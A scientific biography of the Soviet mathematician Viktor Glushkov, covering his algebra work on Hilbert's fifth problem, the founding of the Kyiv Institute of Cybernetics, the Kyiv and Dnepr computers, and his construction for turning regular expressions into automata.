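# Viktor Glushkov: a scientific biography, from algebra in Rostov to the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv

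## Education and work in algebra, 1923–1955

Viktor Mikhailovich Glushkov (1923–1982) was a Soviet mathematician who began in abstract algebra, moved to Kyiv in 1956 to run a small computer laboratory, and turned it into the Institute of Cybernetics. He is best known for a theory of how to design digital machines and for OGAS, a nationwide computer network that was meant for planning the Soviet economy but that the state never built.

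Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, and in Soviet use the word also came to cover computer science and management by computer. From 1950 to 1954 the Soviet press attacked it as an American "reactionary pseudoscience", and libraries withdrew Wiener's book. The campaign was small, with about ten publications, and few of the critics had read Wiener. Meanwhile the state kept building computers. Opinion became more favourable after Stalin's death in 1953. In the summer of 1955 the leading philosophy journal, *Voprosy Filosofii*, published two articles defending cybernetics, two years after printing one of the fiercest attacks on it. Glushkov finished his doctorate that December and came to cybernetics as it was becoming respectable.

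Two Soviet research degrees matter for his career. The Candidate of Sciences is roughly a PhD, and the Doctor of Sciences is a higher degree expected of professors and institute directors. Membership of an academy of sciences, either the USSR's or that of a republic such as Ukraine, ranked above both degrees. Existing members elected new ones to two ranks, corresponding member and, above that, academician.

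Much of what biographers know of Glushkov's early life comes from his own accounts. He talked at length to V. P. Krasnikov, a Kyiv journalist, in the early 1970s, and dictated recollections to his daughter Olga while in hospital in January 1982. The dictated recollections survive in differing edited versions. Boris Malinovsky, an engineer who worked under Glushkov, used both sets of recordings, and most later biographies draw on his books.

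### School, war and two diplomas

Glushkov grew up in Shakhty, a coal-mining town near Rostov-on-Don, where his father was a mining engineer and a keen radio amateur. In *Viktor Mikhailovich Glushkov*, Yuri Revich quotes his story of how he came to mathematics. In the fifth class he built an electromagnetic gun from a magazine design, in which three coils in turn pulled a steel slug along a barrel. It worked badly because the contacts gripped the slug too hard, so he devised a better way of switching the coils. When he then wanted to add a sight, he found he could not calculate the slug's flight without calculus. From then on, he said, he read only with a particular problem in mind.

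Glushkov finished school with distinction in June 1941, as Germany invaded. An artillery school rejected him because of his poor eyesight. The Germans took Shakhty in the summer of 1942, and that autumn they arrested and shot his mother, a member of the town council. He survived in hiding. After the Red Army returned in February 1943, he helped restore the Donbas mines.

That autumn he entered the Novocherkassk Industrial Institute to study heat engineering. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute (KPI), which gives the fullest account of what followed, he joined the fifth and final year of the physics and mathematics course at Rostov University in 1947, after sitting almost fifty examinations to make up the first four years. He received both diplomas in 1948. Kitov (2023) writes in *Pioner informatiki i kibernetiki* that Glushkov was enrolled at both places from 1943. The later date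 is more credible because KPI's account is detailed and Malinovsky, in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, also describes only one year of study in mathematics.

Accounts differ on why Glushkov did not study in Moscow. By his own account, which Revich prints, he had planned to enter the physics faculty of Moscow University with four school friends, but the war prevented it. DataArt, a software company that runs an online exhibition about him, gives a political explanation: he had been with a resistance detachment that the Germans encircled, and the authorities, who suspected anyone with such a past, kept him out of Moscow and Leningrad. The exhibition cites no document for this and misdates his doctorate by three years. He did meet similar suspicion as a student, though. V. G. Ushakov, a fellow student, recalled that their institute nominated them both for a Stalin scholarship and that the authorities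 refused because each had lived under occupation for some months. The war is therefore enough to explain why he did not go in 1941, and official suspicion may have influenced his choices after 1943. If he was barred from Moscow, the bar did not last, since Moscow University gave him a year of doctoral study in 1955.

### Sverdlovsk and the two theses

The Soviet state assigned graduates to jobs, and Glushkov was assigned to an establishment of the new atomic industry in the Urals. According to Revich, he and his wife Valentina had reached Nizhny Tagil when they learned that the ministry had changed his assignment and wanted him to return to Novocherkassk. They had spent all their money on the journey. He instead found a teaching post at the forestry institute in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). According to Kitov, he was recommended by Sergei Chernikov, an algebraist and the dean of mathematics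 at Sverdlovsk University. Glushkov became Chernikov's postgraduate student by correspondence and later headed the forestry institute's small department of theoretical mechanics.

In October 1951 Glushkov defended his candidate thesis on locally nilpotent torsion-free groups in which certain chains of subgroups terminate. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a wheel, in which any two compose to give a third and each has an inverse. In many groups the order of composition matters. The commutator of *a* and *b*, *a*⁻¹*b*⁻¹*ab*, measures how much it matters for those two elements, and equals the identity exactly when they commute. A group is nilpotent if only the identity is left after a finite number of rounds of taking commutators, first of all pairs of elements, then of the results with every element of the group, and so on.

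The 3×3 matrices with whole-number entries, ones on the diagonal and zeros below it form a simple nilpotent group. The order of multiplication matters, but every commutator differs from the identity at most in the top right corner. Such matrices commute with the whole group, so taking commutators repeatedly leaves only the identity after two rounds. The group is also torsion-free, which means that repeatedly multiplying any element other than the identity by itself never gives the identity. Local nilpotency is a weaker condition that requires only that every finite set of elements generate a nilpotent group. The whole group may then be too large to be nilpotent, and a standard way to control such groups is to impose conditions on chains of subgroups, each inside the next. Glushkov's *On some questions of the theory of nilpotent and locally nilpotent groups without torsion* (1952), which the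 journal received four months before his defence, is part of the same work.

Glushkov took a year's leave to work on his doctorate. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, an English text of his 1982 dictation, he says that he wrote the thesis, "Topological locally nilpotent groups", in nine months and defended it at Moscow University on 15 December 1955. Revich and Kitov both name the Moscow algebraist Aleksandr Kurosh as supervisor. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Viktor Mikhaylovich Glushkov*, instead lists Chernikov and Anatoly Mal'tsev, without linking either to a particular thesis. The two lists need not conflict, since Chernikov certainly supervised the first degree and Mal'tsev was a leading authority on these groups. The IEEE Computer Society's obituary, *Victor Mikhaylovich Glushkov*, says that the doctorate rested on results in the theory of graphs, surely a slip for groups.

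### Hilbert's fifth problem

Nearly every biography says that this doctorate solved Hilbert's "generalised fifth problem". Whether that is accurate depends on what the problem was and how much of it was still open.

A topological group is a group whose elements form a space with a notion of nearness, and whose multiplication and inversion are continuous, so a small change in the factors makes a small change in the product. The real numbers under addition and the rotations of a circle are examples. In a Lie group, the elements also have coordinates, like latitude and longitude on the Earth, and multiplication is smooth in those coordinates, so calculus applies. Mathematicians can then study much of the group's structure through its Lie algebra, a vector space of directions at the identity, where the problems become linear.

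The fifth of the 23 problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list concerns these groups. The Norwegian mathematician Sophus Lie had assumed in his theory that the functions describing a group have derivatives, and Hilbert asked how much of the theory would hold without that assumption. Today the question is usually stated as whether every locally Euclidean topological group, meaning one that looks like ordinary *n*-dimensional space near each point, is a Lie group.

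A small example shows why one might hope the answer is yes. Suppose a function *f* on the real numbers is continuous and satisfies *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*), and let *c* = *f*(1). Repeated addition gives *f*(*n*) = *cn* for whole numbers, division gives *f*(*m*/*n*) = *cm*/*n* for fractions, and continuity extends this to *f*(*x*) = *cx* for all real numbers. The function therefore has a derivative, although we assumed only that it was continuous and satisfied the equation.

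For groups in general, the decisive idea was a condition called "no small subgroups", which requires that some neighbourhood of the identity contain no subgroup except the identity alone. The circle group satisfies it, because the rotations of less than 90 degrees in either direction form such a neighbourhood. A subgroup containing a rotation of 10 degrees, for example, must also contain rotations of 20, 40, 80 and 160 degrees, and the last lies outside the neighbourhood. The same happens with any other nonzero rotation in the neighbourhood, because the first doubling to reach 90 degrees lands somewhere between 90 and 180.

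The *p*-adic integers fail the condition. For the prime 5, they are numbers written in base 5 whose digits may run on to the left forever. Two such numbers are close if they agree in many of their last digits, so a number is near zero when it ends in many zeros. The numbers ending in at least *k* zeros are the multiples of 5 to the power *k*. They form a subgroup, because the sum of two such multiples is another, and so is the negative of one. These subgroups shrink towards zero as *k* grows, so every neighbourhood of zero contains one of them, and repeatedly doubling a number in that subgroup never takes it out of the neighbourhood. The *p*-adic integers are a compact topological group, but they are not a Lie group, and no piece of them looks like Euclidean space.

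The condition matters because it supplies the coordinates that Hilbert had removed. If there are no small subgroups, the powers of any element near the identity eventually leave the neighbourhood. An element very close to the identity takes many powers to leave, and those powers trace something like a path. Taking the limit with closer and closer elements gives continuous curves through the identity, which can serve as the directions of a Lie algebra. The hard part is showing that these directions add like vectors.

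In 1952 Andrew Gleason proved that a locally compact group of finite dimension is a Lie group if it has no small subgroups. (A group is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood; the term in Soviet papers of the time was "locally bicompact".) In the same year Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin proved that locally Euclidean groups have no small subgroups. Together, the two results showed that the answer to Hilbert's question was yes.

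That left the locally compact groups that are not locally Euclidean, such as the *p*-adic integers. The generalised fifth problem, as Soviet writers call it, is essentially the question of how these groups are built out of Lie groups. Hidehiko Yamabe answered it in 1953. He removed the restriction to finite dimension from Gleason's theorem and proved that every locally compact group is close to a Lie group in this sense: given any neighbourhood of the identity, the group has an open subgroup *G′*, and *G′* has a compact normal subgroup *K* inside that neighbourhood, such that the quotient *G′*/*K* is a Lie group. For the 5-adic integers, *G′* can be the whole group and *K* the multiples of a high power of 5. The quotient is then a finite group, which counts as a Lie group of dimension zero. If the group is connected, *G′* is always the whole group.

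### What Glushkov proved, and when

By his own account, Glushkov found his solution in 1955, not in 1952 as short biographies often say. DataArt's exhibition dates both the proof and the doctorate to 1952. In the account, as Malinovsky prints it, Glushkov struggled with the basic theorem for three years, often believing at night that he had it and finding the mistake in the morning. In 1955, on a walking tour of the Caucasus with his wife, the idea came to him on an ice field on Mount Kazbek. He wrote the solution down on the train home and spent another six months polishing it. The result ran to sixty pages and proved only one of the theorems. This account implies that he began in 1952, when Revich and Kitov say the problem caught his attention, so the date often given for the solution seems to be the year he started work on it.

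Malinovsky prints the Kazbek story under 3 January 1982, but the entry for that day in *Spohady Viktora Hlushkova*, the Ukrainian text of the dictation, does not contain it. The story may come from the interviews with Krasnikov. In that case it was recorded closer to the event, but still nearly twenty years later.

Journal records are firmer evidence, and they suggest that the thesis and the sixty-page proof were largely separate work. Glushkov's *Locally nilpotent locally bicompact groups* (1955) reached its editors on 31 March 1954. *Locally nilpotent groups without torsion, complete over simple topological fields* (1955) followed in June 1954, and *On the theory of nilpotent locally bicompact groups* (1956) in June 1955. These three papers fill more than a hundred printed pages and, like the thesis, deal with groups of the kind he had studied under Chernikov, now with a topology. If the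 Kazbek tour took place in summer, six months of polishing the proof would have continued past the thesis defence in December. Revich and Kitov say that the dissertation's subject was the solution of the generalised problem, but neither its title nor these dates support that, though the thesis may well have included a special case or an early version of the general theorem.

The general theory appeared in Glushkov's *Structure of locally bicompact groups and Hilbert's fifth problem* (1957), a 39-page survey in *Uspekhi Matematicheskikh Nauk*. The same issue carried *Lie algebras of locally bicompact groups* (1957), a short note he had submitted the previous November. He later remembered the survey as a work of 1959, perhaps confusing it with *On the structure of connected locally bicompact groups* (1959). *The structure of locally compact groups and Hilbert’s Fifth Problem* (1960) is evidently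 an English translation of the survey.

His biographers do not say what the theorem was. Revich only quotes Glushkov's remark that most professors of mathematics could not state precisely what he had proved. Later work on topological groups cites his 1957 survey for a local form of the structure theorem, which is probably the result he meant. It states that near its identity, every locally compact group is a direct product of a compact group and a small piece of a Lie group. For example, the group called the 5-adic solenoid is connected, but a small neighbourhood of its identity looks like a short interval of the real line (the Lie piece) multiplied by a copy of the 5-adic integers (the compact group).

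If that is the theorem, its content was not new in 1955. Kenkichi Iwasawa had proved the product form in 1949 for groups that are limits of Lie groups, and Yamabe's theorem made it possible to extend his argument to the general case. Malinovsky's statement that Glushkov was the first in the world to solve the generalised problem is therefore wrong, at least on the usual understanding of the problem. Kitov claims that Glushkov's result was stronger than that of the American mathematicians and his method simpler. The result was stronger than the 1952 theorems of Gleason, Montgomery and Zippin, the men Kitov names, which do not cover all locally compact groups, but Kitov leaves out Yamabe, whose theorem does. The claim about method is more plausible, and it fits Glushkov's own boast, in Malinovsky's text, that no one in the world had found a shorter proof.

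A new and simpler proof of such a hard theorem was still a considerable achievement for someone who ran a mechanics department at a forestry institute. It made Glushkov's name among Soviet algebraists, but he did not stay in algebra. In Moscow he had lodged with doctoral students from Ukraine, who introduced him to Boris Gnedenko, the director of the mathematics institute in Kyiv, and Gnedenko offered him a job. By the time *Matematicheskii Sbornik* received the 1959 paper, on 2 September 1957, Glushkov had been running a computer laboratory for a year.

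## From laboratory to Institute of Cybernetics, 1956–1962

The laboratory that Gnedenko offered Glushkov had built the first electronic computer in continental Europe. Its founder was Sergei Lebedev, an electrical engineer who worked on the stability of power grids and needed faster calculations than people could do by hand. His team built the MESM (from the Russian for "small electronic calculating machine") at Feofania, outside Kyiv, with about 6,000 radio valves. A commission from Moscow accepted it for regular use in December 1951. By then Lebedev was working on a larger computer in Moscow, and in 1952 he moved there for good.

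Two of his assistants, Lev Dashevsky and Ekaterina Shkabara, ran the laboratory after him. They write in their memoir, *Kak eto nachinalos* ("How it began", 1981), that the whole staff stayed behind in Kyiv, but Glushkov recalled that the best engineers had gone to Moscow.

Gnedenko, a specialist in probability, returned from a year of lecturing in Berlin at the end of 1954. His son Dmitry writes in *B V Gnedenko's Biography by his son* that the Ukrainian academy then put his father in charge of organising a computing centre. A decree of 1955 called for such centres in several Soviet republics. Gnedenko also became director of the Institute of Mathematics, which had taken over Lebedev's laboratory, so he needed someone else to run the laboratory day to day. His preface to Dashevsky and Shkabara's memoir suggests why he was willing to hire an algebraist. He wrote that engineers had designed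 the first computers almost without mathematicians, but that a computer is a logical structure as well as a technical one, and that the two professions should build it together.

Glushkov first visited Kyiv in March 1956. Gnedenko also wanted him for the university, but the dean was unimpressed by a man who had headed a department at a forestry institute. G. N. Savin, the academy's vice-president, doubted that someone used to managing a few people could manage hundreds, but approved the appointment. Zinovy Rabinovich, an engineer in the laboratory, recalled that Glushkov took half a year to decide to give up topological algebra. In the fuller text of his 1982 memoirs, Glushkov was living in Kyiv by July and his wife joined him in August, but in the version Malinovsky edited, he settled the transfer only in the autumn.

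He found at most 40 people, four of them Candidates of Sciences and none a Doctor, working on four projects. One was a special machine, SESM, for solving systems of linear equations by the Gauss–Seidel method. The method starts with a guess for all the unknowns, uses each equation in turn to correct one of them, and repeats until the values stop changing. Little of this work can have remained, since SESM entered service in January 1955, according to Malinovsky's Ukrainian history of computing. Glushkov's main contribution was to make its reluctant designers write a book about it. The second project was a general-purpose computer called the Kyiv, and the other two were secret. One of the secret projects was probably the air-defence system that Rabinovich describes, which tracked aircraft by radar and directed fighters to intercept them. Glushkov worked out a mathematical theory for the interception.

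Glushkov had never built a computer, so Gnedenko allowed him into the laboratory on only three days of the six-day week and made him study on the others, while the Candidates took turns as acting head. The standard book on the MESM listed the cycles of the "central" and "local" controls without explaining the difference between them, and Glushkov concluded that the machine's designers had worked by intuition. He worked out the logic for himself and started a seminar, from which his theory of automata grew.

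### The Kyiv computer

In *The "Kiev" Computer* (1962), Glushkov and Ekaterina Yushchenko, a mathematician who had come from Gnedenko's institute, describe the new machine as it stood on 1 January 1960. It had about 2,300 valves and 10,000 germanium diodes, and it worked with numbers of 40 binary digits and a sign. It could do up to 15,000 additions or 5,000 multiplications a second. The fast memory, made of small magnetic rings, held only 1,024 numbers or instructions. Three magnetic drums held about 9,000 more, and a permanent store contained ready-made routines for functions such as sines and logarithms.

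The Kyiv's main novelty was asynchronous control. Whereas every unit in the MESM kept to a fixed common timing, each unit in the Kyiv started when the one before it signalled that it had finished. Fast operations therefore did not have to wait for slow ones, and engineers could modernise one unit at a time. Solomon Pogrebinsky, one of the designers, joked that the Kyiv was asynchronous because the leaders of its arithmetic and control groups had held the same roles on the MESM and had never managed to agree on how to divide the timing pulses.

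To pay for all this, Glushkov looked for a rich customer and found the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. It ordered a second Kyiv computer, and the contract brought in money and components that the academy could not have supplied. The team built the second machine in Kyiv and installed it at Dubna. The first machine went into service in 1959, according to Dashevsky and Shkabara, though Glushkov gives 1958. The later date fits better with Malinovsky's account, in which the staff moved into the city in 1959 and had to start the computer before their new building had a roof.

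### The Computing Center

In December 1957 the Ukrainian government and academy turned the laboratory into a separate Computing Center, with Glushkov in charge and more than 100 staff. The Center was to have three computers: a factory-made Ural-1, the Kyiv and the MESM. It never received the MESM, because the laboratory had dismantled it at the end of 1956 and given it to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute for teaching.

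Ukraine had few computer specialists, so Glushkov recruited people from other fields and retrained them. He looked for enthusiasm and an ability to work in a team. Vladimir Skurikhin, for example, who would lead some of the centre's work on industrial automation, had specialised in heavy electrical machines. Housing helped with recruitment. The academy normally gave an institute one to three flats in a new block, but it gave the Computing Center an entire building.

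Teaching was harder to arrange, because only professors and Doctors of Sciences could combine it with a full-time research post. Party officials obtained exemptions for the centre's Candidates of Sciences. When staff travelled to other university cities, Glushkov also required them to lecture there and look for promising students in their third or fourth year, before the state assigned them to jobs. He tried to give the centre's staff suitable topics for doctoral theses. The first theses began to appear in 1960, and by 1982 the institute had 60 Doctors of Sciences.

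Glushkov also worked out rules for managing a large staff. The first was that theory should come before practice, however urgent the practical work seemed, because a little thought might reveal a more general task that covered many orders. His best example was T. P. Maryanovich, who had six people to fill eight orders from different customers, each for a computer model of a particular system. When Maryanovich asked how he was supposed to manage, Glushkov told him to drop the individual models and create one language in which anyone could describe such systems. This language became SLENG. Glushkov then called the customers together and persuaded them that it was what they had needed.

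A second rule was to take on long projects only if they could be split into stages, each useful in itself, and small projects only if they led to something larger. The third, which he called decentralised responsibility, was to give each deputy an area and not overrule individual decisions in it. When staff complained to him about how his deputy Vladimir Mikhalevich had allocated flats, he refused to consider the complaint. He argued that a director who takes five minutes to cancel a decision that a subordinate spent hours on will soon have no real subordinates. He and Mikhalevich would discuss only the general principles behind the decisions. He said the system worked with two levels of management but failed with three, because his deputies insisted on doing everything themselves.

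### The quarrel with Gnedenko and Shkabara

Glushkov built up the new centre partly by taking several young specialists from the Institute of Mathematics. He won over one of them, Mikhalevich, on a long walk in the woods by promising him faster promotion. The two institutions also argued over property, even cars. Glushkov blamed Shkabara for making matters worse. He called her a weak researcher who set colleagues against one another, and he made getting rid of her one of his first aims. By contrast, Gnedenko's preface describes her as selfless and enterprising, and says that without her and Dashevsky there might have been no Computing Center.

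Shkabara moved to the Institute of Mathematics, where she and Gnedenko worked with the heart surgeon Nikolai Amosov on an electronic machine for diagnosing heart disease. They finished assembling it in early 1960. According to Glushkov, the pair then campaigned for a separate Institute of Cybernetics, arguing that his centre was only a computing centre, and the newspaper *Vechernii Kyiv* supported them. He saw this as an attempt to take his best people and leave him with a calculating station. They also seem to have had a scientific case, since their diagnostic machine was cybernetics in the full sense and had come from outside his centre.

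Party officials and the academy's leadership sided with Glushkov. In February 1962 the Computing Center became the Institute of Cybernetics, and it later took over Amosov's department. *Khronika-2005*, a history of the Institute of Mathematics (Samoilenko, Strok and Sukretnyi 2005), dates the change to 1961, but both Glushkov and his opponents give 1962. According to Glushkov, Gnedenko resigned and left for Moscow only after this defeat, having also fallen out with his own deputies. The biography by Gnedenko's son puts the move in July 1960, about a year and a half before the renaming, and mentions no quarrel.

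The argument resumed in print with Dashevsky and Shkabara's memoir. In January 1982, a year after it appeared, Glushkov complained that his old opponents were writing books to minimise his part in creating the Kyiv computer. He then largely conceded the point, saying that Dashevsky had done most of the work and that he himself had only found new uses for the machine and written one section of a book about it. But he insisted that Gnedenko and Shkabara had done even less.

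The 1962 book, which carries Glushkov's name, is fairer to them. In its preface, he and Yushchenko credit Gnedenko with starting the project and supervising its first stage together with Dashevsky and Yushchenko. Glushkov replaced Gnedenko for the final stages. The preface also singles out Shkabara among those who did "important independent work". In 1964 she published another book on the machine with Dashevsky and Pogrebinsky. Dashevsky and Shkabara's memoir describes almost the same division of labour, adding that they and Pogrebinsky had devised the basic design.

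Glushkov may even have been too modest. He wrote two chapters of the 1962 book. Dashevsky left for the Institute of Gas in 1958, according to Malinovsky's entry on Dashevsky in the *Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine* (2007), so someone else must have overseen the last months of work on the machine.

The two sides disagree more seriously about what the Kyiv computer was for. Dashevsky and Shkabara say it was intended from the start to control industrial processes as well as to calculate, so the idea would predate Glushkov's arrival. Glushkov and Yushchenko describe it simply as a computer for scientific and engineering calculations, though they note that its separate units could be reused in control equipment. On this evidence, Glushkov's claim to have extended its uses is reasonable.

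### One machine for many factories

Soviet factories in the 1950s automated their processes with analogue devices, which represented quantities such as temperature with continuously varying signals such as voltages. Engineers had to build a separate device for each process, and the method suited only processes that fairly simple differential equations could describe. In a digital computer, a program describes the process, so the same machine can control a furnace or a chemical plant. At a conference in Kyiv, Glushkov proposed a universal control computer of this kind, built with transistors.

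Almost everyone opposed him. Vadim Trapeznikov, a leading Moscow specialist in automatic control, and his colleagues said it could not be done. The computer specialist Mikhail Shura-Bura also spoke against it, and Glushkov recalled that Lebedev's team "mostly laughed in their beards". They were thinking of valve computers, which filled large rooms and needed air conditioning. But Malinovsky was already developing transistor circuits in Kyiv. He became chief designer of the new machine, later called the Dnepr, with Glushkov as scientific supervisor.

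The unit that connected it to the plant made it a control computer. Instruments produce continuous signals, so one set of converters turned these into binary numbers for the program. A second set turned the program's results into signals that could operate the equipment.

The fuller version of the memoirs gives the length of the machine's binary numbers as 16 bits and the date of the conference as June 1959, while Malinovsky's version gives 26 bits and June 1958. Malinovsky designed the machine and is unlikely to have printed the wrong word length, so 26 is almost certainly correct. The year is less clear, because Malinovsky mentions elsewhere that Glushkov spoke at an all-union computing conference in Kyiv in 1959, which favours the later date, but there could have been a conference in each year. Glushkov claimed a world record for the speed of the project, which ended in July 1961 and so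 took either two or three years, depending on the conference date.

### Steelmaking by telegraph

While Malinovsky's team designed the Dnepr, other groups tested the control programs on the Kyiv computer. They chose several plants, including a shipyard in Mykolaiv, a soda works and the Dzerzhinsky steelworks in Dneprodzerzhinsk, more than 500 km from Kyiv.

The steelworks used Bessemer converters, vessels in which a blast of air burns the carbon out of molten iron. The blow took 12 to 14 minutes, and the operator had to stop it when the carbon content was right. If he stopped too late, the steel was fit only for cheap goods. Operators therefore tended to stop early and send a sample for analysis. The vessel stood idle for the 30 to 40 minutes this took, and then they often had to blow again.

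In the trials, instruments measured the flow of air, the transparency of the flame and other quantities. A device converted the readings into telegraph code and sent them directly into the Kyiv computer, which calculated when to end the blow. The result went back to the operator, who still controlled the converter. Glushkov thought that no director would trust such expensive equipment to a machine he did not understand. If the steel solidified in the converter, the plant would have to blow the vessel up, at a cost of tens of millions of roubles, and someone would be held responsible. Using the computer as an adviser also halved the technical problem, because the link had to turn readings into numbers but not numbers into movements of the controls.

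To persuade the directors, Glushkov arranged contests. For three days the best operators ran the process unaided, and for another three days ordinary operators ran it with the computer's advice. He reported that the operators with the computer's advice did better in every contest, with output up by 10–12% in steelmaking and 4% in soda. These are his own figures, recalled two decades later, and three days is a short time to separate the effect of the advice from that of changes in raw materials.

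Dashevsky and Shkabara give a much lower figure for the steelworks. In the 1960 trial, when the shop's manager ordered operators to follow the computer's advice, the average cycle time fell by 2.7%. That would raise output by about 2.8%, roughly a quarter of what Glushkov claimed. The two accounts may describe different runs. But Dashevsky and Shkabara helped design the Kyiv computer and had no motive to play down its success, so their figure is safer to use.

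The directors asked for the trials to continue. Glushkov refused, saying he needed the computer for calculations. He invited them to order a Dnepr instead, which gave him customers before a prototype was built.

### Getting the Dnepr built

The Soviet seven-year plan provided for no computer factory in Ukraine. Glushkov went to Olga Vashchenko, the Ukrainian Party secretary responsible for defence industry, and the two of them then went to Nikolai Podgorny, the republic's Party leader. Regional economic councils ran much of industry at the time, so the republic could decide the matter itself, and Vashchenko assigned the work to the Radiopribor plant in Kyiv. Such lobbying took up much of Glushkov's time. He once calculated his efficiency as an organiser at 4%, because he had to speak to 25 officials before the government would even consider a problem.

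A Soviet institute normally built a prototype and had a commission approve it before the authorities chose a factory, whose engineers often had to redesign the machine to suit their tools. Glushkov had the institute and Radiopribor's design bureau work together on the Dnepr from the beginning. The plant's director started making ten machines before the state commission had seen the first, which Glushkov admitted was slightly illegal. The commission approved the Dnepr after it ran in a dusty room at 50°C, and production began in July 1961.

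An American transistor computer, the RW-300, was controlling part of a Texaco refinery in Texas in 1959, two years before the Dnepr went into production in June 1961. Glushkov wrongly believed that the Americans had started work on a similar machine earlier but had put it into production only at the same time as the Dnepr, and that the Soviet Union had caught up in this field. The Dnepr stayed in production for ten years, about twice as long as most computers of the period. Two of them ran the large display at Soviet mission control during the Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975.

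## The theory of automata and the Lenin Prize, 1956–1964

Part of the mathematics Glushkov needed for designing computers already existed. In the 1930s Claude Shannon in the United States and Viktor Shestakov in the Soviet Union had found that logical formulas could describe switching circuits like those in telephone exchanges. For example, if a lamp lights only when two switches are both on, the circuit computes "A and B". Simplifying a circuit's formula lets an engineer build the circuit with fewer components. This method works only when the output depends only on the present input. A computer also contains memory elements, so its response to a signal depends on earlier signals, and engineers were still designing such circuits largely by intuition.

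### The seminar

Glushkov's seminar started from *Automata Studies*, an American collection edited by Shannon and John McCarthy. It was published in 1956 and translated into Russian the same year. In his 1982 memoirs, Glushkov complained that the first article, by Alan Turing, was needlessly complicated. But Turing wrote nothing in the volume. Its first article is by the American logician Stephen Kleene, so Glushkov probably meant that one.

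Alexander Letichevsky, whom Glushkov had hired against Gnedenko's wishes, was a regular member of the seminar. In a recollection quoted by Malinovsky, he called Julia Kapitonova, Glushkov's favourite student, the "soul of the seminar". Letichevsky thought that Glushkov had chosen automata for tactical reasons, because an algebraist could apply a great deal of existing mathematics to them and because they would interest engineers, who had no adequate theory of devices with memory. The seminar also worked through the design of the Kyiv computer, so its members could see which parts of the theory helped.

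### What Kleene had proved

A finite automaton is a model of a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and that symbol determine its next state. The state is its only record of what it has read. A ticket barrier, for instance, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person walking through locks it again. If we mark some states as accepting, the automaton sorts all strings of symbols into those that leave it in an accepting state and those that do not.

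Kleene, who was studying networks of idealised nerve cells, found that such a machine can pick out exactly those sets of strings that regular expressions describe. A regular expression combines single symbols by three operations: choice, written `|`; sequence, written by placing expressions side by side; and repetition any number of times, including none, written `*`. The expression `(ab|b)*a` describes any run of the blocks `ab` and `b`, in any order, followed by `a`. It matches `a`, `ba`, `aba` and `bbaba`, but not `ab` or `aa`.

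Some sets of strings have no regular expression. In *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1964), Glushkov gives the example of all strings whose length is a perfect square. An expression for this infinite set would need a repetition around some non-empty string. Each repeat of that string adds the same number of symbols, say three, so the set would have to include strings with an endless series of evenly spaced lengths, such as 4, 7, 10, 13 and so on. The gaps between squares keep growing, so no such series exists among them.

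Glushkov acknowledged in the same book that Kleene had proved a similar theorem first, for nerve networks and with a more awkward definition of regular sets. He wanted a simpler, algebraic version that designers could use, with a definite procedure for converting expressions to automata and another for converting automata to expressions. His method for turning an automaton into an expression lists the routes from the start to an accepting state that pass through no state twice, then inserts at each state the loops that lead back to it.

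### Glushkov's construction

The procedure that bears his name goes the other way, from an expression to an automaton. For (ab|b)*a, it works as follows.

The first step is to number every occurrence of a symbol from left to right. This gives (a₁b₂|b₃)*a₄, in which the two *a*'s count as different symbols, as do the two *b*'s.

The second step is to list the positions that can come first in a matching string. These are 1, 3 and 4, because a string can begin with either block or, if there are no blocks, with the final *a*. Only position 4 can come last.

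Third, list the positions that can come directly after each one:

| Position | Symbol | Positions that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 |
| 2 | b | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | b | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | a | none |

The last step makes each position a state and adds a start state, 0. Arrows run from 0 to the positions that can come first, and from each position to those that can follow it. Each arrow is labeled with the symbol at the position it points to. The accepting states are the positions that can come last, plus 0 if the expression matches the empty string, which this one does not.

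The resulting automaton has five states. From state 0, an *a* leads to both 1 and 4, because that *a* might begin a block or end the string. Mathematicians call an automaton with such choices nondeterministic, and it accepts a string if at least one route ends in an accepting state. To run it, we keep track of every state it could be in. For *aba*, the first *a* gives {1, 4}. The *b* leads from 1 to 2 and from 4 to nowhere, which leaves {2}. The last *a* gives {1, 4} again, which includes the accepting state 4, so the automaton accepts *aba*. For *ab*, the run ends at {2}, so the automaton rejects the string.

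An expression with *n* symbol occurrences gives exactly *n* + 1 states. According to *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back* (2014), later refinements often need fewer. Robert McNaughton and Hisao Yamada proposed the construction independently in the United States, and *Small NFAs from Regular Expressions* (2010) dates their paper to 1960 and Glushkov's to 1961. Two versions of Glushkov's memoirs disagree about the order. In the version Malinovsky edited, the Americans got similar results later than Glushkov did. In the fuller text, they did the same work but their papers took a long time to reach Kyiv. The publication dates make the second account easier to believe.

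Programs that search text, including the Unix command *grep*, use the construction to turn a search pattern into an automaton. It also matters for XML, a format for structured documents. The XML specification requires patterns in which the next symbol can match only one position. The expression `(ab|b)*a` doesn't meet this requirement, since an initial *a* could be at position 1 or 4, but `b*a(bb*a)*` describes the same strings and does.

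Unlike the modern version, Glushkov's own version in *Introduction to Cybernetics* makes each state a set of positions, such as {1, 4}, so the automaton never has a choice of next state. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott had published the same technique in 1959. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the length of the expression. Glushkov also allowed the designer to start from several expressions at once, one for each output signal.

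### From behaviour to circuit

In *Some problems in the synthesis of digital automata*, Glushkov (1961) divided circuit design into stages. In outline, the designer describes the circuit's behaviour, finds an abstract automaton that behaves this way, reduces the number of states, and builds the automaton from memory elements and logic gates.

Suppose a device receives a stream of *a*'s and *b*'s and must light a lamp whenever the string so far matches (ab|b)*a. Starting from {0}, the sets of positions that can occur are {0}, {1, 4}, {2}, {3} and the empty set, which follows two *a*'s in a row and which the automaton never leaves. The automaton again has five states, but each letter now leads to exactly one next state.

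The states {0}, {2} and {3} are interchangeable. The lamp is off in all three, and from each of them an *a* leads to {1, 4} and a *b* leads to {3}. They therefore respond identically to any later input, and the designer can merge them. The device then has three states: lamp off but able to come on later, lamp on, and lamp off for good. The smaller automaton also makes the behaviour easier to describe: the lamp is on when the last symbol was *a* and there have never been two *a*'s in a row.

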